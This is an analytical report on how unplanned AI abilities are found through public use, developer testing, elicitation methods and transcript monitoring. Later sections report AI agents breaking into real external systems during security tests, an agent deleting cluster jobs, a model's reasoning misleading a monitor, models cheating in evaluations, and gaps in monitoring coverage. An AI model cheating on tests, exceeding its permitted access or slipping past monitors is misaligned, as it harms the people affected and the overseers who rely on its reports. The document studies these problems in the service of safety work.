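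How long wide use keeps revealing new abilities depends on how finely people sort them. If translation from French and translation from Spanish count as separate abilities, new ones will keep turning up for much longer than if both count as "translation". *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* reports the same problem with its own data, where the way items were sorted determined whether new ones seemed to run out.

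Developers also tend to check their results repeatedly during testing, and one who stops at the first reassuring estimate may just have had a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below some level, say 10%. In a simple version, the gambler starts with $1, which is multiplied by 1.1 after each session without a new failure and by 0.1 after each session with one. As long as the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler at best breaks even on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%, however often the developer checks. If no new failures occur, this takes 32 sessions, close to the 30 that the rule of three gives.

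Li, Hays and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on about 5,000 records of people using AI coding agents. Another model had sorted the failures in these records into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind started at about 15%, and the method needed roughly 3,000 sessions to confirm that it was below 10%. So even in one fairly narrow line of work, new kinds of failure kept appearing for a long time. The same calculation would work for abilities, but it wouldn't show how important the undiscovered ones were. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for failures, since a very rare one may do enormous damage.

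Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related method to estimate how much of models' knowledge had not yet appeared in their answers. They repeatedly prompted nine models to name mathematical theorems and diseases, checked the answers against reference works, and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. The older GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702) but had a lower estimated total (1,064 versus 1,189). Depending on the model and subject, 19% to 100% of the estimated total had already appeared.

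These totals include only what the same prompts would eventually bring out. If a model could prove a new theorem but had only been asked to list old ones, the totals would leave that ability out. The estimates are therefore more useful for measuring how thoroughly people have explored one kind of request than for predicting what a different kind would reveal.

### Who is in a position to notice

Seven groups of people might see an unplanned ability first, and they differ more in what they can recognise than in how much they see.

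| Group | When they get the model | What helps them notice | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | During training | Training records and unreleased versions | Similar jobs and deadlines |
| Hired testers | Before release | Paid time to probe the model | Instructions about what to look for |
| Government institutes | Sometimes before release | Expertise in areas such as weapons and hacking | Often only a few days |
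| Specialists in other fields | At release | They can tell a remarkable answer from an ordinary one | Their own work |
| Hobbyists | At release | Patience and strange requests | Few people listen to them |
| Ordinary users | At release | Enormous numbers of exchanges | They rarely run a second trial |
| People seeking misuse | At release | A strong motive to keep trying | Very little, but they won't report it |

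Ordinary users see most displays of an unplanned ability, but a specialist is much more likely to understand one. Medicine provides some evidence on how often specialists make discoveries before companies do. Doctors in the United States can prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, and they sometimes find that the drugs work. For 29 new drugs approved in 1998, the medical literature of the next five years described 143 new uses. Practising clinicians had discovered 82 of these uses (57%) independently of company and university researchers.

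The 57% is probably a fair sign that users with the right expertise can compete with a product's developers. It may be too low, because a new use that a doctor shared with only a few colleagues would not appear in the literature. Von Hippel and DeMonaco, in *Market Failure in the Diffusion of Clinician Developed Innovations*, found that clinicians typically put little effort into spreading their discoveries, although it helped when they did. On the other hand, a published new use may turn out not to work, and the count gives minor and major uses equal weight.

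Doctors are also unusually well placed to notice unexpected effects, because they see many patients, know what normally happens to them, and meet them again after treatment. An AI user may have the expertise but try the model only twice, or use it all day for tasks that wouldn't reveal a new ability. Outsiders account for seven of the ten cases in the AI record, a higher share than the clinicians' 57%, but ten cases are too few for the difference to mean much. The record is also biased towards outsiders, because if a developer's staff find an ability before release, the company may advertise it as a feature, and nobody will list it as a surprise.

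Another advantage of outsiders is their variety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the diversity of outside evaluators as unmatched, especially where developers come mostly from a few places and backgrounds. This diversity matters most for abilities that any one programmer has almost no chance of finding. A hundred beekeepers or court interpreters might discover more of these than another million programmers.

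### Abilities that a chat product hides

A company trains a model to act as an assistant, gives it hidden instructions, and often filters its inputs and outputs. The assistant may avoid guesses it can't support, so it will seldom show an ability to make bold but accurate ones. It also answers messages instead of continuing them, while skill at chess and at naming authors first attracted attention in models that just continue text.

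Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a product's safeguards can hide a model's true limits from outside testers, and that caps on queries can leave testers with too few results to draw conclusions. They suggest giving evaluators a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and has its filters switched off.

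If a chat product never shows an ability, its users can't discover it, however many of them there are. They can't misuse it either, so the delay does less harm while the ability stays hidden. But refusals hide abilities rather poorly. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several small safety-trained models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Ordinary users will stop after one or two refusals, so the people most likely to discover a hidden ability are those who want it badly enough to keep asking.

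### Permission to look, and somewhere to report

Outside evaluators often get little time with a model before release. Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to investigate an odd result.

The kind of access evaluators have also matters. With "black-box" access, they can only send prompts and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible word. "White-box" access includes the model's full internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. Jones and colleagues used word probabilities for most of their forecasts because repeated sampling takes far more computation, so their method would be hard to use with only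 black-box access. Companies have reason to be cautious about access because an evaluator could leak trade secrets and supervising one takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards already used in other industries, such as secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements, could address most of these concerns.

Uninvited researchers also face legal risks. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that leading companies' terms of service prohibit much independent safety research, so someone who tries to get a dangerous answer out of a model can lose their account or be sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

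People who look for ordinary software flaws already had better protection. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). In January 2026, the security company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it can protect researchers only where a company chooses to adopt it (HackerOne, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a safe harbour should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and notes that developers could promise this on their websites without waiting for a new law.

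Legal protection matters for testing abilities such as breaking into computers, where the test itself looks like misuse, though a hobbyist testing a model's chess doesn't need it. The abilities that look like misuse when tested are also the ones other people most urgently need to hear about.

Someone who notices a new ability then has to report it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most recorded only the model's name, although developers also need to know the exact version and how the person was using it.

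Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Someone who finds a flaw common to five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms. The researchers' own system, FLARE-AI, lets a person send one report to several companies and public databases. They conclude that reporting AI flaws is decades behind reporting software flaws.

These channels are for flaws and incidents, and a surprising ability may be neither. A dangerous one could count as a hazard, which some of the forms accept. But a user who found that a model could tell when old letters were written would have no obvious form to fill in and would probably post about it on social media, where the developer might never see it. Adding a box for "unexpected ability" would take very little work, though it would attract many mistaken reports.

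### Models that only the developer can use

When a company uses a model only internally, the public has no chance to find its abilities. Suppose the staff and their automated agents have a million exchanges a day with it, a thousandth of the public figure in the first example. An ability with a p of one in 100 million would appear about once every 100 days. Even if someone recognised every display, the mean wait would be 100 days, the same as with a billion public exchanges a day and a q of one in 1,000. If staff recognised displays no more often than the public, the mean wait would be about 270 years.

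Those figures are too pessimistic for abilities close to the staff's own work. If their tasks were 100 times as likely to call for a certain programming skill, the model would display it once a day. Staff who recognised one display in ten would then report it after ten days on average. OpenAI's employees quickly found new failures in the long-running model that the company gave them to try. The longest delays are more likely for abilities in law, medicine, languages and other fields that few of the staff know well.

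Careful choice of testers can make up for small numbers. Suppose a company lent an unreleased model to 200 specialists who had 50 exchanges a day each. That is only 10,000 exchanges in total. If one in 10,000 displayed an unplanned ability and the specialists recognised half of the displays, the first report would take two days on average. (The figures are invented, and finding the right 200 people would be the hard part.)

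Replaying old conversations could also help, because it tests an unreleased model on realistic requests from the public. It works less well for agents that act on files and websites, since someone has to simulate the results of every action. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating the tools these agents use, including for internal use, but left employees' conversations out of their main experiments.

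### Finding out who notices first

Developers' discoveries often lack the public date that users' discoveries usually have. A developer could fix this by giving an outside body a sealed list of the abilities its staff had recognised before each release. A year later, the outside body would open the list and compare it with what users had posted. If most of the users' discoveries were already on the list, the staff had usually noticed first. Abilities on the list that no user had mentioned would show what wide use misses.

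Stored conversations could show why a discovery took as long as it did. Once a user had reported an ability, the developer could search earlier conversations, with identifying details removed, and count how many times the model had already displayed it. If there were 1,000 earlier displays, the delay arose because users didn't recognise the ability, and q was probably around one in 1,000. If there were only two or three, the ability was rare, and better ways of recognising it would have saved little time.

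Researchers could also compare delays for models with very different numbers of users. According to the formula, the same ability should take ten times as long to discover in a similar model with a tenth as many exchanges. If the delays were about the same, a small group of enthusiasts who try everything new would probably be making most of the discoveries, and another hundred million ordinary users would hardly shorten the delay.

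## What developers' own tests find and miss

A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company has it, but first it has to decide what to test for.

### How a planned test works

A developer runs a planned test, or evaluation, by picking an ability, writing tasks that require it and choosing how to score them. It may also pay skilled people to try difficult tasks, so that it can compare the model with a person. Staff then run the model on the tasks, usually several times each, and check the score against a level they set beforehand. Large developers often cite a low score as a reason a model is safe to release, so the test has to show that an ability is weak or absent.

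Developers don't design tests for abilities that nobody has thought of. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), and ran a few tests of its own. Even with that many benchmarks, a skill that none of them required would not have changed any of the scores.

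A developer can also choose the right task and still miss the ability, because its methods don't bring the ability out or its scoring doesn't catch it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a developer's tasks call for 40% of a model's unplanned abilities, its methods bring out 80% of those, and its scoring catches 90% of what comes out. It will find 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29%, of the abilities. Bringing out every ability the tasks call for would raise this only to 36%, while doubling the share of abilities they call for would raise it to 58%. A developer with a narrow set of tasks has more to gain from adding new kinds of tasks than from improving how it draws out abilities on the existing ones.

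### Getting a model to show its full ability

Testers usually try easy ways of eliciting a capability before ones that take more work or computation. They reword the request, add a few solved examples, give the model tools, let it make many attempts, and finally fine-tune it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compares such methods by how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores 40% on a test, and a better prompt raises its score to 60%. If the model would need training computation C′ to score 60% with the old prompt, the prompt's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

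| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times as much |
| Examples | A few solved problems in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Tools | A calculator, search engine, calendar and others | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | No change |
| Repeated attempts | 100 answers, with a trained checker choosing the best | Over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
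| Fine-tuning | Further training on cleaned technical text | About 5 on science and technical tests, over 67 on maths | No change |

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, and most are minimum estimates. For example, a model with 6.7 billion weights and several tools beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much computation. The tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The gain was limited to certain tasks, since a tool such as a calculator doesn't help a model write poetry.

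The fine-tuning in the last row used about 10% as much computation as the original training. That is much more than a model needs to learn the right format from a few examples, so the fine-tuning probably added some mathematical ability instead of revealing ability the model already had. Most fine-tuning in the survey used less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

If developers increased their training computation fourfold each year, a ninefold gain in computation would equal about 19 months of growth. A tester who didn't know about step-by-step prompting would therefore have been about 19 months behind in judging what models could do on the affected tasks. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protective measures before tests show that a model is dangerous, in case someone later finds a way to make it more capable.

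Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, so asking for step-by-step reasoning adds less than it used to. But the length of the reasoning and the wording of the request can still matter a great deal, as they did when Claude Fable 5.2 named authors and Veo 3 completed patterns.

### Skills locked behind a password

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, it is hard to tell whether the training revealed a skill or taught one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the full skill without the password. They knew how much skill there was to recover because they could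 also test each model with the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill in coding and maths. Recovering it on a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. Training the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised them above Llama's own level but not to their hidden level, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have understated what it could do. The problem would be worse for an ability that exceeds human skill, because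 nobody could write good examples of it.

Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, though it doesn't need examples to copy. In one method Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model wrote 640 answers per round, and they trained it on the best 64, breaking ties at random. If a model gets 20% of its answers right, about 128 of the 640 are correct, and it can learn entirely from correct ones. If it gets 0.1% right, a typical round has one correct answer or none, so at least 63 of the 64 training examples are wrong. The method recovered most of the coding skill but did much worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at it.

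Skills that researchers hide deliberately may be easier to recover than skills a model picked up by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at these tasks before locking them, which probably made the skills more prominent. In a separate experiment, tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. Fine-tuning on a subject outside the locked ones wasn't very effective at recovering the locked skills. So fine-tuning is a good way to measure an ability that testers already suspect, but it won't do much to reveal one that nobody has thought of.

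### Small blue circles and women in hats

Some abilities appear during training before ordinary prompts can elicit them. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some models produced them after about 8,000 training steps and others never did.

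The researchers then tried two other ways to elicit the ability, using saved copies of the model from different points in training. In one, they exaggerated the colour in the request, asking for a stronger blue than they wanted. In the other, they added the concept "blue" directly to the model's internal activity. Both methods worked from about 6,000 steps in every run, and neither worked much before that. The models therefore seem to have acquired the ability at about 6,000 steps, although in the successful runs ordinary prompts didn't elicit it until 2,000 steps later.

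The gap was much larger with photographs of celebrities. One model was trained without pictures of women wearing hats. From about 500,000 training steps onward, the researchers could get it to produce such pictures by changing its internal activity, but ordinary prompts never worked in 2 million steps. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the finished model lacked the ability.

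These models are very small, and Park and colleagues chose the missing combination in advance, so they knew which internal change to try. Language models learn from far messier data, and nobody has shown that most of their abilities go through a hidden stage like this. If they do, developers who test a finished model with ordinary prompts will date some abilities too late and miss others.

### Reasoning already in the base model

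Two results from 2025 suggest that some open language models could already reason much better than their usual answers showed. Both involved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model that Alibaba built for mathematics.

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du improved a model's answers without training it further. A model normally chooses one token at a time, so it can start an answer in a way that looks promising but leads nowhere. Karan and Du instead favoured answers that were probable as a whole. They raised each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. Their program couldn't list every possible answer, so it repeatedly rewrote part of a draft and tended to keep the more likely version. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, the score rose from about 50% to 75%, close to the 79% that reinforcement learning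 achieved.

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised a model's score on math problems by 21 percentage points, while rewarding correct answers raised its score on the same problems by 29 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model increasingly wrote out its reasoning as computer code, which was already associated with better answers before the training. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families.

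Mingqi Wu and colleagues raised serious objections to the random-reward result in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the same model completed more than half of the problems word for word. It had probably seen them in training, so some of the gains from random rewards may have come from memory. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably helped. Possible memorization also weakens Karan and Du's maths result, though they reported gains on coding problems and with a model from another family.

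Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu argued that several papers of this kind had reported scores that were too low for the base models, because the researchers used poor prompts or settings. This criticism does less to weaken the claim that the ability was already there. If better prompts alone produce part of the gain, the base models could do more than their first scores suggested, and the papers' own baseline tests had failed to elicit it.

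Reinforcement learning may do more than reveal what a base model can already do. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, reported that long training produced models that could solve some problems the base model failed at no matter how many attempts it made.

### One model invents tests for another

People can only write tests for abilities they have thought of, so some researchers have had models write the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model as a "scientist" to invent tasks for a "subject" model, which could be a copy of the scientist.

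The search starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a random selection from the archive and proposes a new kind of task. It writes the task's instructions and scoring method as a computer program, checks them for mistakes and adjusts the difficulty. The scientist rejects the proposal if it isn't different in an interesting way from the most similar tasks in the archive. Otherwise, the subject attempts the task several times. The archive records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

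With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 generations produced 1,330 sufficiently new tasks, which fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, law and creative writing. Each task cost about 10 cents to create. GPT-4o solved a new 17-clue version of a famous logic riddle, but sometimes failed to carry out three simple arithmetic operations in a row.

Lu and colleagues then asked people to check the tasks and the scoring. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid, and their marks largely agreed with the automatic ones, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement). The automatic scoring was slightly too generous and was least reliable on very difficult tasks, where an unexpected ability would matter most.

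In one of the paper's examples of a surprising success, GPT-4o was asked to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The front view seems to show an object 7 units tall, a square of 4 units with a triangle of 3 on top, but the side view is only 5 units tall, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid anyway, with a height of 3 units in one sentence and a total height of 5 in another. The paper presents this as good spatial reasoning.

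After 5,000 generations, about one proposal in five was still new, so the search was far from finished. The choice of model to act as scientist also made a large difference. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented tasks for GPT-4o, the search found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many of them were stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echoes. Using several different models as scientists would therefore uncover a wider range of tasks than running one for longer.

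"New" here means new to the archive, and most of these successes would not have surprised OpenAI. The search also can't easily recognise an answer beyond the scientist's own understanding. More recent models might do better, but they still find it difficult to design good tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. METR's staff probably applied a higher standard than Lu and colleagues' filter, which only checked whether a task was interestingly different from its neighbours. For finding unplanned abilities, many varied, easily produced tasks may be more useful than a few excellent ones.

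### Asking thousands of questions at once

Developers can also collect questions that people already want answered and give them all to the model. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

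The model did not need elaborate elicitation. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking computation. OpenAI did need a long list of problems, however. With a success rate of 9%, someone who tried ten of the problems at random would have had nearly a 40% chance of getting no results and might have given up.

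OpenAI already knew the model was good at mathematics, so the exercise measured how strong a known ability was. It revealed less about other kinds of ability than Lu and colleagues' search did, but the individual results were far more important. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Museums and archives could supply similar lists of undeciphered messages, unidentified specimens and undated letters, though the answers would often be harder to check.

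Bulk questioning has met some resistance. TechSpot reports that a group of leading mathematicians asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI refused, saying it needed to keep evaluating its internal models. The mathematicians have good reason to want access to a system whose results they are supposed to build on. But if developers stopped testing hard problems before release, they would discover their models' capabilities later.

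### Harder tests and less time

Models are becoming too capable for many of the tests that developers rely on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that models' skills in AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of METR's tasks in early 2026, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, gives Opus 4.6's time horizon as 12 hours, with an upper confidence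 limit of 60 hours.

The essay also describes how Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate a junior researcher's job. Tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 had reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said it could not. Their opinion is useful evidence because they knew the model well, but outsiders can't check it as they could a test score.

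Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. According to the essay, having two people attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Ten specialists working full time would need eight weeks. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, it would grow by more than a third in eight weeks, so some of the new tasks might be too easy by the time they were ready.

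Abilities that require judgement are harder to measure because a computer can't simply mark the answers. METR has started testing some of them, including scoring philosophical arguments. Models still did worse than people at this task, according to Newsroom America. A low score on such a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than a failed maths problem would be, because people may disagree about what a good answer is.

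Even when people are watching for an ability, it can take months to agree on whether a model has reached a certain level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came nearly four months after that date, and METR had access to extensive private data.

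Developers now sometimes release new models only weeks apart, so a developer may replace a model before a long trial of it ends. METR had ten working days to run its own tests on Mythos 5.1, while a trial of whether AI helps people with biological work took months. Results from an old model are still useful as a minimum, because its successor can usually do at least as much. But a finding that the old model lacked an ability is only weak evidence that the new one lacks it.

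A model may also underperform on purpose, so that a test understates its ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how another AI reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote during its evaluation, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. The review also found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which would tend to raise its scores. Testers have good reason to check for deliberate underperformance, though this check depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting the model's thinking. Deliberate underperformance isn't needed to explain any of the late discoveries in the dated record, since people had usually not asked the right question or had not asked it often enough.

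### Measuring what the tests miss

A company could measure how well its testers find unexpected skills by hiding some in a model. One team would train 20 unusual skills into the model and lock each behind a password, and a second team would test the model without knowing what the skills were. If the second team found 12, its detection rate would be 60%, though with only 20 skills the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The trial would test the team's choice of tasks as well as its elicitation methods. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments tested only elicitation, because their testers knew which skills to look for. The detection rate for abilities that arise by accident would probably be lower.

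The company could measure poor elicitation separately by repeating last year's tests on last year's model with this year's methods. The model's weights would be the same, so any improvement from better prompts, longer reasoning or more attempts would show how much the original testers had missed. The company would need to score results from new tools and extensive fine-tuning separately, because these can add abilities as well as reveal them.

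An automated search could then check how wide a range of tasks the developer's tests covered. After the developer finished testing a model, several other models would generate tasks for it, and specialists would confirm its successes. If they confirmed 300 abilities and the developer's tests had covered 210 of them, the tests would have missed at least 90. The developer could check those 90 for any it should have known about before release.

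## Whether the records of what models do are read

A developer that misses an ability in testing may still have examples of it in stored transcripts, which record the instructions a model received and everything it wrote and did in a run. In the invented cipher case, the transcript with the deciphered postscript went unread for 50 days. In 2026, several real incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI went undetected for longer, although the companies had the records.

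### How much of the record anyone checks

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists several ways the company monitors its own use of its models. Staff notice odd behaviour while they work, software checks stored coding sessions and proposed code changes, a security team watches the computer systems, and outside users can send in reports.

The software that checks stored sessions is itself a language model, which reads all or part of a transcript and looks for certain kinds of bad behaviour. A second stage filters out likely false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. These details come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page document. The blogger also lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the monitors covered:

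| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor checked |
|---|---|
| Answers with long reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other answers with long reasoning and tool use | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security tests. The break-ins involved six runs and, according to ai.rud.is, happened in the traffic where monitoring covered 0.2%. If the company sampled whole runs at random, it had about a 1.2% chance of checking any of the six. If it sampled single exchanges, it had a 63% chance of checking at least one from a run of 500, but the monitor would then have judged one step of a job that lasted many hours.

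In another case there was no transcript to check, because Anthropic was not logging one employee's use of AI. An agent working for that employee deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. The company thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this.

Companies also have to keep records long enough. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. That is rather short for unplanned abilities, because the median delay before someone noticed one in the dated record was about a month. By then, the company might already have deleted the first transcripts that showed the ability.

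### Why monitors miss what nobody built them to find

A monitor for sabotage would correctly not flag the deciphered postscript, because breaking an old cipher for a historian isn't sabotage. The transcript would go back into storage as harmless. Most unplanned abilities would probably look harmless too, at least at first.

A company could instead tell a monitor to flag anything surprising, but then it would need many more readers. Suppose the monitor flags 10,000 odd transcripts a week, ten of them show a real unplanned ability, and staff read 50 chosen at random. They would read one of the real ones about every 20 weeks. If a reader recognised the ability only one time in four, the average wait would be 80 weeks. Ranking the flagged transcripts by how dangerous they look would help staff find break-ins sooner, but it would delay the discovery of abilities that look harmless.

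Monitors can also make the same mistake as the model they are checking. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on transcripts of the three break-ins by its models. They would have caught two but missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The monitor accepted this description and concluded that nobody was being harmed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. It may therefore be worth running some monitors that see only a model's actions, not its explanation. Similarly, a reader who sees a model call its own answer "a well-known solution" might attribute a new ability to memory.

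A correct warning helps only if someone takes it seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. People who see many false alarms a day tend to expect the next warning to be false too.

### Searching without a list

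Some methods examine how people use a model without starting from a list of known problems. Anthropic described an early one, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description that leave out private details. Analysts then browse the groups without reading the conversations.

Anthropic tried Clio on a million conversations. Coding was the most common use, but Clio also found groups of conversations about interpreting dreams and running fantasy games. In a test on about 19,000 made-up conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped staff find a network of accounts that were producing search-engine spam through requests that had looked innocent individually.

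Clio would work less well for finding rare abilities. To protect privacy, it drops groups with too few users, so a remarkable exchange with only one person would never appear. It also groups conversations mainly by what people asked for. If a model correctly dated old letters for a thousand students, an analyst might see a group called "help with historical documents" and have no reason to think the answers were unusual.

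Anthropic has since used privacy-preserving analysis on about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. It wanted to know whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. A study like this might well find surprising successes, but it is meant to describe how people use a product Anthropic already understands fairly well.

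*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models review past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it. The models first look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quote the evidence and rate how serious the problem was. Finally, models group the cases to find common themes.

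In one conversation, a user who had felt an earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, then insisted there was no evidence of one in the user's area. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. A third asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and the program deleted whole rows. A judge could hardly have spotted this mistake before the user ran the program and complained.

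Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely as ordinary ones to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. That is a useful but modest improvement, because if one ordinary conversation in 500 contains a violation, a judge would still have to read about 250 of the selected ones to find one. The method also reproduced differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already pointed out, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. This suggests that the judges detect real differences, though it doesn't show how many unknown differences they would find.

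Sheahan also tested different models as judges. GPT-5 was better than o3, and o3 was better than o1, both at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at rating their severity. o1 was only about a year old at the time, so this kind of search had become practical recently. A company that still had its old conversations could run the new judges on them.

To find unplanned abilities, the judges would need to look for a different reaction, such as a user writing "I didn't know you could do that." Many such messages would be about features that OpenAI advertises, but a judge could check them against a list of those features. The method would still miss users who don't mention their surprise, and it would not work on automated runs, where there is no user to react.

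Choosing which conversations to examine is becoming a research problem. OpenAI's LASER method picks out the data most worth evaluating by combining reasoning models with simple statistical classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, usually after training on examples. The method should save much reading, but a classifier trained on past problems is presumably more likely to select conversations that resemble them.

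### Delays in the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 were mostly unexpected actions, not new abilities. The companies already knew that their models could break into computers, and any model that can use a website can fill in a form on it. But the incidents show how long something important can remain in a company's records before anyone finds it, and that time is also part of the delay in noticing a new ability.

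In the table, detection means the responsible organisation realised what had happened, and disclosure means the affected people or the public learned of it.

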